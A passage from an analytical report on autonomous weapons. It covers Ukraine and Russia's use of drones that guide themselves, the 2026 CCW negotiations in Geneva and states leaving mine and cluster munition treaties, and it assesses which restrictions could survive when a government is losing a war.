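Practical need explains most of this use. Both armies in Ukraine adopted terminal guidance at about the same time because both faced jamming. Russia removed the modems from its V2Us between July and November 2025, when its troops were slowly gaining ground. Ukraine was under more pressure but reportedly kept people in charge of most attacks. The manufacturer that claims the clearest autonomous killings says it tried the drones only once.

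This is the opposite of what one would expect if defeat were the main cause, but it is weak evidence. Ukraine depends on weapons and money from democracies whose voters might object to killing without human approval, so its restraint may reflect its allies' views rather than its own confidence. It may also be less restrained than it says. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows how its leaders expected the war to end, and a government that is gaining ground can still fear running out of money or soldiers before it wins.

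A retreating army may also turn to autonomous weapons out of need, because it loses the control stations and pilots that steer its drones. Officers would then adopt these weapons to solve practical problems one by one, without any leader deciding to gamble.

Ukrainian investigators could use evidence they already collect to separate the effect of losing ground on Russia's use of autonomous drones from the effects of jamming and pilot numbers. They could pair sectors where Russian troops are retreating with sectors where they are advancing, matched for jamming and number of pilots, and compare the share of drone wrecks without antennas. A higher share where Russia is retreating would suggest that losing has an effect of its own. The investigators would still have to allow for commanders sending their newest drones to the most important sector, whether Russian troops are advancing or retreating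 there.

### Has an autonomous strike widened a war?

No known autonomous strike has brought a new country into a war. The attack in Zaporizhzhia killed three people in a city that Russia had bombed for years with human-controlled weapons, and there is no sign that Ukraine responded to it differently than to earlier attacks. Turkey had already entered the war in Libya before anyone reported an autonomous attack there. There are too few confirmed cases, though, to rule out a small risk per strike. If each autonomous attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing in another country, there would be about a 90% chance that none of the first 100 did so.

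During the attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026, a drone struck near the entrance to the German embassy at around four in the afternoon, according to Meduza's *Russian drones hit central Kyiv, killing at least 6* (2026). No public evidence shows whether a person chose that spot, the drone's guidance picked it, or air defences knocked the drone off course.

On the night of 9 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, a NATO member, and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Nothing suggests that these drones were choosing their own targets. Poland called the incursion deliberate, Russia denied planning to hit anything there, and President Trump said it could have been a mistake. Despite this uncertainty about Russia's intent, NATO held consultations and sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern members, but did not attack Russia.

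## Where the international negotiations stand

On 21 November 2026, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva, the 128 member states gave their expert group two more years to write rules on autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. Most of the states at the conference wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia and the United States did not, and CCW members decide by consensus.

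### From informal talks to a draft text

The CCW's members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013. Experts met informally annually for the next three years, and in 2016 the members set up the Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, under which humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons and people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, ended without agreement on next steps, as the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reported.

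In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026. He wanted it to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate the rest. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject that December, and 166 states voted for a second a year later. These resolutions led to a report and to consultations in New York, but the drafting stayed in Geneva.

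In November 2023, CCW members asked the expert group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament called this "a carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The wording let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same text as those that did not. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the elements "a monumental result" when he presented them a week later, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

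### The September 2026 text

The agreed elements cover weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. A weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack choose both its specific target and its time, according to the fullest press account, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

| Subject | Agreed in September 2026 | Missing or still in dispute |
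|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people |
| Restrictions | appropriate limits on scale, types of target, duration and area; a way to stop the weapon where feasible | requirements for predictability, reliability and traceability |
| Human control | "control and human judgment" under a responsible chain of command | whether this adds anything to existing law |
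| Changes to a weapon | no agreement | legal review after a modification; limits on software that alters its own mission settings |
| Responsibility | people cannot transfer it to a machine | how to enforce this in practice |

The prohibitions add little to existing law, which already forbids weapons that nobody can use lawfully. The French delegate praised them as clear, but the Brazilian delegate complained that negotiators had diluted them. The ICRC sided with Brazil, noting in a working paper that the group had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and had mostly confirmed general principles, 日本時事新聞 reports.

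The ICRC wants states to adopt two new bans. The first would cover autonomous weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict. Many states supported it, and Brazil argued that existing law already prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The second would cover autonomous weapons that target people, and it would change the law much more. Soldiers are lawful targets, so a machine may currently attack them if it can distinguish them from civilians and from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Under the second ban, the 2024 test near Bakhmut, in which ten quadcopters reportedly killed two Russian soldiers, would have been illegal even if every drone had worked perfectly.

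Negotiators had argued for years over how to describe human control. In September 2025 they were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), a report by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The final text uses the shorter phrase "control and human judgment", and Italy's delegate said people could exercise these directly or indirectly. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the reference to control creates no new legal standard. On that reading, a commander who sets a search area and a time limit may already have exercised enough control.

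Brazil also regretted the loss of wording on reliability, predictability and traceability, which it said had been in every earlier version. Some of that wording was already missing in January 2026, when participants at informal talks asked the chair to restore language on all three, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the final cuts, which also removed references to the design and development of weapons. Rules on design would apply years before a war, when a government is under less pressure to ignore them.

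The two gaps concerning changes to a weapon matter most for keeping control. If a drone's software is allowed to enlarge the drone's search area, the limits its commander set do little to restrict it. An army that installs new software every few weeks may soon be using a weapon that its lawyers have never assessed. France listed both gaps as unresolved, and the United States said the group needed more time to decide when states should review modified weapons.

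### Escalation and governments close to defeat

Neither the chair's summary of the elements nor the account in 日本時事新聞 mentions a rule on escalation, pre-delegation or states about to lose a war. This is partly because the elements are based on humanitarian law, under which the legality of an attack does not depend on whether it will escalate the war. A raid on radars that also serve a nuclear warning system could therefore comply with all the elements.

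Some of the restrictions would still reduce the danger indirectly. A limit on duration, for example, also limits pre-delegation. But states only have to set "appropriate" limits, and a navy could argue that two months is appropriate for an autonomous submarine.

The duty to be able to stop a weapon applies only where this is feasible, so it would be weakest for a losing army with few working control stations and radio links.

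The text does not cover pre-delegation to people. The Iranian officers who acted on general instructions in the 2026 war probably chose the targets and timing themselves, so their drones would not count as autonomous weapons under the September definition.

In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice came closer than any other court to making an exception to humanitarian law for a losing state. It found that using the weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this finding, and the president's casting vote carried it. No government appears to have asked for a similar exception for autonomous weapons.

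The legal form of any new rules will matter a great deal to a losing or cornered government, because it could abandon a voluntary guideline immediately but not a binding protocol. The CCW is a framework to which members add protocols, each covering one type of weapon and binding only the states that ratify it. Under Article 9 of the convention, a state that withdraws from a protocol stays bound for another year. If it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war is over.

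### Three plans for the expert group

The expert group's mandate ended with its September report, so the Review Conference had to decide what came next. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted the group to negotiate a protocol within a year. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted five years of work on a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031.

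| Plan | What the group would write | Deadline for a text | Meeting days before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | a protocol | 2027 | 25 |
| Peru | a protocol | 2028 | 30 |
| United States | a non-binding text | end of 2029 | 30 |
| Adopted mandate | an instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 20 |

The adopted mandate gives the group fewer meeting days than any of the three proposals would have, and ten fewer than the group needed just to agree on the elements.

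In its working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that states can revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratifications. It added that well-used autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states replied in their own paper that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements in treaty talks instead of discussing them again.

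France and Germany were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October. Britain did not sign, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Britain has previously argued that existing international law is enough, and in September it asked for a mandate with broad support without saying whether the group should negotiate a treaty. France had taken a more flexible position in September, when its delegate said that a negotiating mandate was one possibility and that France would help find a mandate everyone could accept.

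### How one state can stop a meeting

CCW members make decisions by consensus rather than by voting. The president presents a proposal, which is adopted only if no state objects. A state that dislikes a proposal can let it pass and put its reservations on record, as Turkey did in September. The same practice applies to procedure, so one state can hold up a meeting by refusing to accept its agenda. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted by Løvold (2026) in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, writes that consensus "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement".

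Russia has used this power mainly against observers, the organisations that may speak at meetings but are not members. One observer, the European Union, has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2024 Russia demanded that non-governmental observers speak only once, informally, after states had finished their discussions, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*. The members' annual meeting in 2025 had no general debate and lasted 31 minutes. Its Ugandan president had accepted the job on condition that the meeting take this short form, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

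In the week before the Review Conference, two smaller CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war ended without adopting their agendas. Russia had insisted that observers speak in a single session at the end of the day, and that this session end if any state complained of politicised remarks. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States objected too, although it shared Russia's opposition to a treaty.

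Russia then blocked the agenda of the Review Conference on its opening day, 16 November, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and had to drop its formal review of how the convention was working. Delegates still discussed autonomous weapons, but the dispute used up time that supporters of a treaty needed more than opponents did.

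Under the consensus rule, Austria could have blocked a weak mandate just as Russia blocked a strong one, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that did not aim at a protocol. But without a new mandate the expert group would have stopped meeting, and Russia and the United States could have accepted that more easily than states that wanted new rules.

### The night of 20 November

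Early in the conference, a clear majority backed Peru's plan, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. The table tracks the mandate's central wording over the next few days, as reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

| Time | What the group would do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
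| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | elaborate an instrument |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" would be, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and then any presumption that the instrument would become one. Russia still refused to accept "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Other delegates suspected that this was a bargaining tactic, since a negotiator without authority to agree is hard to persuade.

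Under the final mandate, the group will examine how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help states comply, and whether states need to codify or develop that law. In 2028 the group will recommend whether to adopt the result as a binding protocol. The recommendation requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it again.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The group will now write the instrument itself, whereas the 2023 mandate asked only for its elements. Løvold sees an open-ended process that leaves both opponents with a veto. These judgements are compatible, because the group may well produce a more detailed text by 2028 even though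 nothing agreed in November makes Russia more likely to accept a binding one.

Russia and the United States would have been free not to join a protocol, so it is less obvious why they fought so hard over one. They may expect a treaty to harm their interests even if they stayed out, for example if allies refused to host weapons it prohibited or companies refused to supply parts for them.

### Counting supporters

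Supporters of a treaty have far more votes in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution urging CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

All five states that voted no had recently been at war or had helped Russia in its war. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in February. North Korea had sent troops to fight for Russia, and Belarus had let Russian forces invade Ukraine from its territory. Ukraine and Iran, which were defending themselves against these states, did not vote no. This does not show that being at war made governments vote no, because Russia and the United States had already resisted a ban in 2021, before Russia's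 full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But the vote does not support the idea that governments afraid of defeat are the main opponents of new rules, since the strongest opposition came from powers that were attacking weaker countries.

The figure of 163 also overstates support for a binding treaty, since an "instrument" can be voluntary. In August, over 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). By the middle of the Review Conference the count had reached 98, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news site Jurist makes a weaker claim, that the same 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Even the smaller September total would have won a vote in the CCW, since it included 70 of the convention's 128 members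 by Human Rights Watch's count.

### Why governments disagree

Russia told the September session that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepts that people must control them but wants each state to choose how. Israel has long held that existing law is sufficient and that the weapons may have humanitarian benefits. The strongest version of this argument is that a rigid ban could stop an army from using a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than its soldiers do. If software improves as fast as its makers expect, rules written in 2028 could be badly out of date by the time enough states ratify them.

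Supporters of a treaty reply that leaving the choice to each state means there is no common standard. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Two armies could both claim human control even if one has a person approve every strike and the other only marks a target area on a map. Each would suspect the other of cheating, and no agreed rule would settle the dispute. This argument holds even if the weapons become very accurate.

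In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the conference, the ICRC urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. After the conference failed to agree on negotiations, it repeated its call for a treaty and pointed to signs that AI can act in ways its developers and users do not control. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, said that armies were already using the technology and that waiting for a binding treaty put civilians at risk.

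China takes a position between the two camps. It told the September session that it supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate that all sides could accept. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and its criteria for these included being impossible to switch off once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support this ban without giving up much.

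India wants the expert group to continue its discussions without rushing to a treaty. Its ambassador said that states "inhabit different security realities" and warned against stigmatising new technology. India has fought wars with Pakistan and China, and neither has accepted binding limits on autonomous weapons. India also opposes parallel sets of rules, which a treaty outside the CCW would create.

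Ukraine has reason to favour limits because Russia has more people and more money, and a ban that both sides obeyed would remove one of the dangers Ukraine faces. But Ukraine is also short of soldiers and is testing drones that choose their own targets, which gives it reason to avoid limits. Zelenskyy reflected both interests in his September speech to the United Nations, asking for the process to slow down but offering no limit that Ukraine would accept on its own.

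Some governments doubt that a treaty is worth having if the main military powers stay out. Singapore's delegate said that many states would consider a binding instrument the "gold standard", but that it would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building these weapons. Japan has made a similar point. Its neighbours China, Russia and North Korea did not support the October resolution, so a protocol might restrict Japan but not them.

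### A treaty outside the CCW

States have twice gone outside the CCW to negotiate a ban on a weapon, and both times it took less than a year and a half. In May 1996 the CCW's members agreed only to tighten the rules on landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban, which they signed in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Its talks began in February 2007, three months after a CCW review conference failed to agree on negotiations, and produced a treaty in May 2008.

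Two days before the Review Conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, cited both treaties when she urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" for autonomous weapons. After the conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about new rules will have to seek them elsewhere. The CCW's record supports their view. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. Its members adopted a protocol in 2003, but it mainly deals with clearing up explosives after a war. They last banned a weapon in 1995, when they outlawed lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle.

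The General Assembly offers another way around a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus. Five days later its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. In 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, where Russia had already used them on a large scale. Many armies had also decided they could do without mines and cluster munitions, but few think the same of drones that still work when the radio link fails.

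South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned in September that moving the talks elsewhere would deepen divisions. Russia called the idea counterproductive. Supporters of a treaty can prepare a separate process while the expert group continues, though small diplomatic missions would struggle to attend both. In 2027, the group will meet in Geneva from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. Its chair will report on progress to the CCW's members at their annual meeting from 10 to 12 November.

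## Which restrictions could hold when a state is losing

One objection to banning autonomous weapons is that a government fighting for its survival will use any weapon that might save it, so a ban would restrain only governments scrupulous enough to obey it. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, makes the first half of this argument in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*: "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." Recent events partly test this objection. Between 2024 and 2026, six governments that were fighting Russia or feared an attack by it tried to get out of treaties banning anti-personnel mines or cluster munitions.

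### Five governments leave the mine ban

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans mines that go off when a person steps on them or comes near, but still allows soldiers to detonate mines by hand. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence* recommended on 18 March 2025 that the four countries leave the treaty to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister said much the same in April. Lithuania had just become the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty.

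| State | Treaty | Notice to the UN | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Ukraine | mines | 18 July 2025 (suspension) | never, according to the other members |

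Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions. In its notice of withdrawal from the treaty banning them, published as the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), it explained that it had signed hoping its neighbours would follow, but Russia had stayed out and then used the weapons widely in Ukraine. Lithuania left the mine ban for more practical reasons. It expected mines to slow an invasion, strengthen its other barriers and wear down the attackers' nerves, according to the UN Security Council's *Instrument of Withdrawal* (2025). In its notice to the UN Security Council (2025), Poland complained that an enemy could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint".

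These five countries were all at peace when they legally withdrew, and they did so because they thought they might lose a future war. Under both treaties, a withdrawal takes effect six months after the notice unless the country is at war by then, in which case it stays bound until the war ends. A government that wants to be free of either treaty during a war therefore has to give notice at least six months before the war starts.

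A longer notice period would make it harder to leave the treaty before an expected attack. A government convinced that an attack is a year away could leave in time with six months' notice, but not with two years'. However, governments might refuse to join a treaty they could not leave. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, raises this worry even about the existing rule.

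The five withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty were the most yet from any humanitarian disarmament treaty (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). They were still few compared with the 162 countries that remain members (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026), and the five that left all border Russia or its ally Belarus.

### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty in wartime

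Ukraine could not leave the anti-personnel mine ban treaty because it was already at war. President Zelenskyy signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but in July the government sent the UN a one-sentence notice that it was suspending the treaty. Parliament backed the suspension, which is to last until Russia's aggression ends, with 299 votes. Zelenskyy said Ukraine wanted "at least parity" with Russia, which had never joined the ban, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine passes bill to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty*.

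The mine ban has no clause on suspension, so Ukraine invoked Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argued that it had accepted the mine ban relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that it could not have foreseen the invasion.

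In *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reply that members promised never to use mines "under any circumstances". Any government that joins a weapons treaty can foresee being in a war, even if it cannot foresee which one. The two groups also read Article 73 of the Vienna Convention as ruling out the use of Article 62 once fighting breaks out between states.

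Kolb agrees that Ukraine is still bound but finds the question closer. Under Article 62, a government cannot invoke changed circumstances if it actually foresaw the change, but it may still be able to if it merely could have foreseen it. Ukraine may have joined on the unspoken condition that it would not have to fight a mine-laying enemy without mines of its own. However, no international court has accepted a plea of changed circumstances since the Vienna Convention came into force in 1980, and Ukraine could not have suspended the treaty at once without consulting the other members. Kolb also considers treating the suspension as a milder form of withdrawal, but it would then have to wait until the end of the war, as a withdrawal would.

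In December 2025, at a meeting Ukraine did not attend, the other members of the Mine Ban Treaty affirmed that no member can suspend it. This made little difference at the front. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine*, a 2026 assessment, accuses the country of the most serious violations in the treaty's history because it has used, produced and stockpiled banned mines, though Russia has used far more.

The objection is therefore right about Ukraine's conduct, but Ukraine had already failed to comply with the ban before the invasion. Members have four years to destroy their stocks. Ukraine's deadline passed in 2010, and in 2022 it still had more than three million banned mines. The United States, which never joined the treaty, sent Ukraine more in late 2024.

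Ukraine's allies did not punish it either, though most of them are members of the mine ban treaty. Switzerland and a handful of other states objected formally, but no major supplier is known to have cut off aid over mines. This fits poorly with Appel and Prorok's argument that a government will behave better if its allies have ratified the rules. Allies seem unwilling to enforce a rule against a country they regard as the victim, and those are the losing countries they are most likely to be arming.

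### Four questions

A restriction is more likely to hold when a state is losing a war if it takes effect before the crisis, outsiders can detect a breach, the losing side gives up little by obeying it, and something other than good faith deters a breach. The table assesses seven kinds of restriction against these conditions. The assessments are judgements, some based on thin evidence.

| Restriction | Acts before the crisis? | Can outsiders see a breach? | Cost to a losing side | What deters a breach |
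|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that target people | only if it covers possession | rarely | high if it is short of infantry | stigma, fear of trial |
| Limits on area, duration and target type | only if built into the weapon | area often, target type rarely | low near a neutral border, high at the front | neighbours who might join the war |
| Self-deactivation when the link is lost | yes, if built in | sometimes | high for small drones, low at sea | danger to its own forces |
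| Human control of nuclear launch | yes | almost never | low with a large arsenal | rulers' fear of an accident |
| Hotlines and incident agreements | set up before, used during | yes, when nobody answers | almost none | its own need to be believed |
| Export and component controls | yes | from wrecks and trade records | higher prices, delays | penalties for suppliers |
| Refusals by AI developers | yes | sometimes | low if others will sell | staff and public opinion |

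### Weapons that hunt people

The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people resembles the mine ban, because both cover devices that attack whoever they detect. But anti-personnel mines are distinct objects that a government can count and destroy, while a drone that hunts lorries can be made to hunt soldiers by adding one entry to its target list.

The software will often be able to recognize people already, because developers commonly train recognition programs on COCO, a free collection of images covering 80 everyday kinds of object, including people, dogs and buses. An investigator who found the label "person" in a captured drone could not conclude that the drone had attacked anyone, since the drone could use the same label to avoid people.

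Obeying a rule that autonomous drones may search only for vehicles would also weaken a state's defence. Much of the infantry on the front in Ukraine moves on foot in groups of two or three, so these drones would miss most of an assault. The defenders could still attack the soldiers with piloted drones, including those controlled through optical fibre, but only while they had pilots.

A ban on owning these weapons would restrain a cornered regime more than a losing army. Rules on conduct in war usually don't cover a government that shoots at demonstrators, whereas a possession ban also applies in peacetime. Revolts are also often short. Only nine days passed between the first protests in Timișoara in December 1989 and Ceaușescu's execution. A regime that had never owned drones that find and attack people would have to buy them, train crews and test the software in about that time, while an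 army in a four-year war would have time to do this several times. A ruler who expected a revolt could still prepare in secret or stay out of the treaty.

### Limits on area, time and lost links

Limits on target type are probably the least likely of these rules to hold when an army is losing, because a commander can widen a drone's target list or search area in minutes, and the change leaves so little trace that nobody outside the unit will know.

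Limits on area are easier to check near neutral borders, where they matter most for escalation, because a neutral country will have the wreck of any drone that comes down on its territory. A rule could forbid autonomous attacks within a certain distance of a neutral border, based on the drone's range. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone can fly about 17 kilometres with ten minutes of battery left and about 67 with forty. If the crew launches it from further away than that, it cannot reach the border even if its navigation fails.

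A losing state whose main front lies elsewhere would give up little by keeping to such a rule, and it has good reason not to bring in another enemy. The rule would be harder to keep at a border that the enemy's supplies cross. Russia, for example, has strong reasons to attack weapons entering Ukraine from Poland.

Governments have more than a century of experience with weapons that must switch themselves off. Under a Hague convention of 1907, a floating sea mine had to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lost control of it. Under the mines protocol that CCW members tightened in 1996, at most one in ten mines scattered from aircraft or artillery may still be intact after 30 days, and at most one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

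These milder rules have outlasted the stricter ones in some places. When Lithuania gave notice that it was leaving the mine ban, it promised to keep obeying the 1996 protocol. In its earlier notice on cluster munitions, it mentioned buying types with self-destruct features. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dropped geographic limits on American mines, but the new directive still refers to "non-persistent" mines, as Abramson reports. An army can accept a mine that stops working after a month because the battle has usually moved on by then.

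Small drones are different because they are made autonomous so that they can keep working after losing contact with the pilot. If every drone had to shut down when it lost contact, the enemy could defeat it with a jammer. A narrower rule, like the one in an older American directive, would let a drone finish attacking a target that a person had already marked but not look for a new one. Suppose jamming cuts off 80 of every 100 drones, 60 of them after the pilot has marked a target. The shutdown rule would waste all 80, while the narrower rule would waste 20. A losing army might accept the narrower rule, though it would keep losing those 20 out of every 100 drones.

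A state that deploys armed autonomous submarines has its own reasons to limit how long they stay armed. A submarine that nobody can contact may sink the state's own ships, and it makes a ceasefire harder to offer. A timer that disarms the submarine after a week solves both problems, and a navy can build it in long before a war. But a government that wants its submarines to remain a threat after it falls will leave the timer out.

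### Nuclear launch and the telephone

Most nuclear powers give up very little by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made that promise together in Lima in November 2024. Nobody can check whether a state keeps it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years. The promise is believable because rulers themselves have much to fear from a machine that might launch by mistake. Automating a launch system would also be slow and difficult for a government whose front was collapsing.

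A promise that a human will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons doesn't specify which human. A ruler who fears a surprise attack can give launch authority to a dozen officers in the field without breaking this promise, and a small nuclear power close to defeat seems more likely to do this than to build a system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter. A stricter promise would also rule out giving field officers that authority in advance, but governments with vulnerable leaders would find that promise much harder to make.

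*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Fujimoto and Benz, argues that it may be too early for AI arms control. It points to confidence-building measures, which reduce danger through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. Hotlines and incident agreements are the oldest kind. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they agreed on rules for encounters between their warships and aircraft at sea, and their navies then met every year to review incidents.

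A hotline's usefulness depends on what the other side is willing to say. In Syria on 7 February 2018, American officers called their Russian counterparts about an armed column approaching a base with American troops. The Russians said the column wasn't theirs. The Americans bombed it and killed many fighters, including Russian mercenaries. Although the call didn't save the men in the column, it let both governments treat the battle as something other than a clash between their armies.

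Warnings can pass between hostile governments too. When Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Belarus, Russia's ally, warned Poland during the night that some were coming, as Poland's top general later confirmed. A losing state could similarly warn a neutral neighbour when it loses contact with its own drones. Such a warning requirement is one of the few restrictions that directly serve a losing government's interests, since it needs neighbours to believe its accidents are accidents. Its main weakness is that a government with a record of lying may not be believed.

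### Parts, conditions and refusals

Supply controls do not depend on a desperate leader's choices. Western governments have restricted chip exports to Russia since 2022, but investigators keep finding Nvidia's Jetson computers in Russian drones. These computers are easy to smuggle because they are the size of a credit card and have thousands of civilian uses.

Controls can still raise the price, but for cheap drones this may not matter much. Suppose a guidance computer costs $250 and smuggling triples the price. A $300 drone fitted with one would then cost $1,050 instead of $550, still far less than a Lancet. Controls should work better on large weapons with few makers, such as long-range underwater vehicles. They also work better against a regime with only one or two suppliers, if those suppliers want to apply them. Myanmar's generals buy from China and Russia, which have shown little interest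 in applying controls.

A supplier can also attach conditions. When the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in July 2023, Ukraine's defence minister promised not to fire them into Russia or at cities, and to record where they were used so that crews could clear the duds. Although Ukraine was fighting for its survival, it accepted these limits because it needed the shells. An ally might set similar conditions for autonomous weapons, supplying drones only if a person approves each target and keeping the source code so that the buyer could not easily remove the approval step.

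The conditions a supplier places on its weapons tend to weaken as the war goes badly. For months the United States refused to let Ukraine fire long-range American missiles into Russia. It gave permission in November 2024, when Russian troops were advancing and North Korean soldiers had joined them. A supplier that doesn't want its ally to lose will be similarly tempted to drop the requirement that a person approve a drone's strikes.

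AI developers can refuse military work before a war begins. In 2018, after its employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Joseph Redmon, who created the widely used recognition program YOLO, said in 2020 that he had stopped his computer vision research, partly because of its military uses. Other programmers continued to publish new versions of YOLO.

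Refusals are likely to matter less for small drones than for larger systems. A program that finds tanks in a video runs on a cheap computer, and anyone can download something similar. Language models that could plan attacks or coordinate thousands of drones are much harder to build. If the few companies with the best ones refused, a losing state would have to use weaker models, at least until the freely available ones caught up. Those are currently months behind, so a refusal would delay the state by roughly that long. Fujimoto and Benz also note that several leading AI companies already have partnerships with defence contractors.

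### The case for leaving armies free

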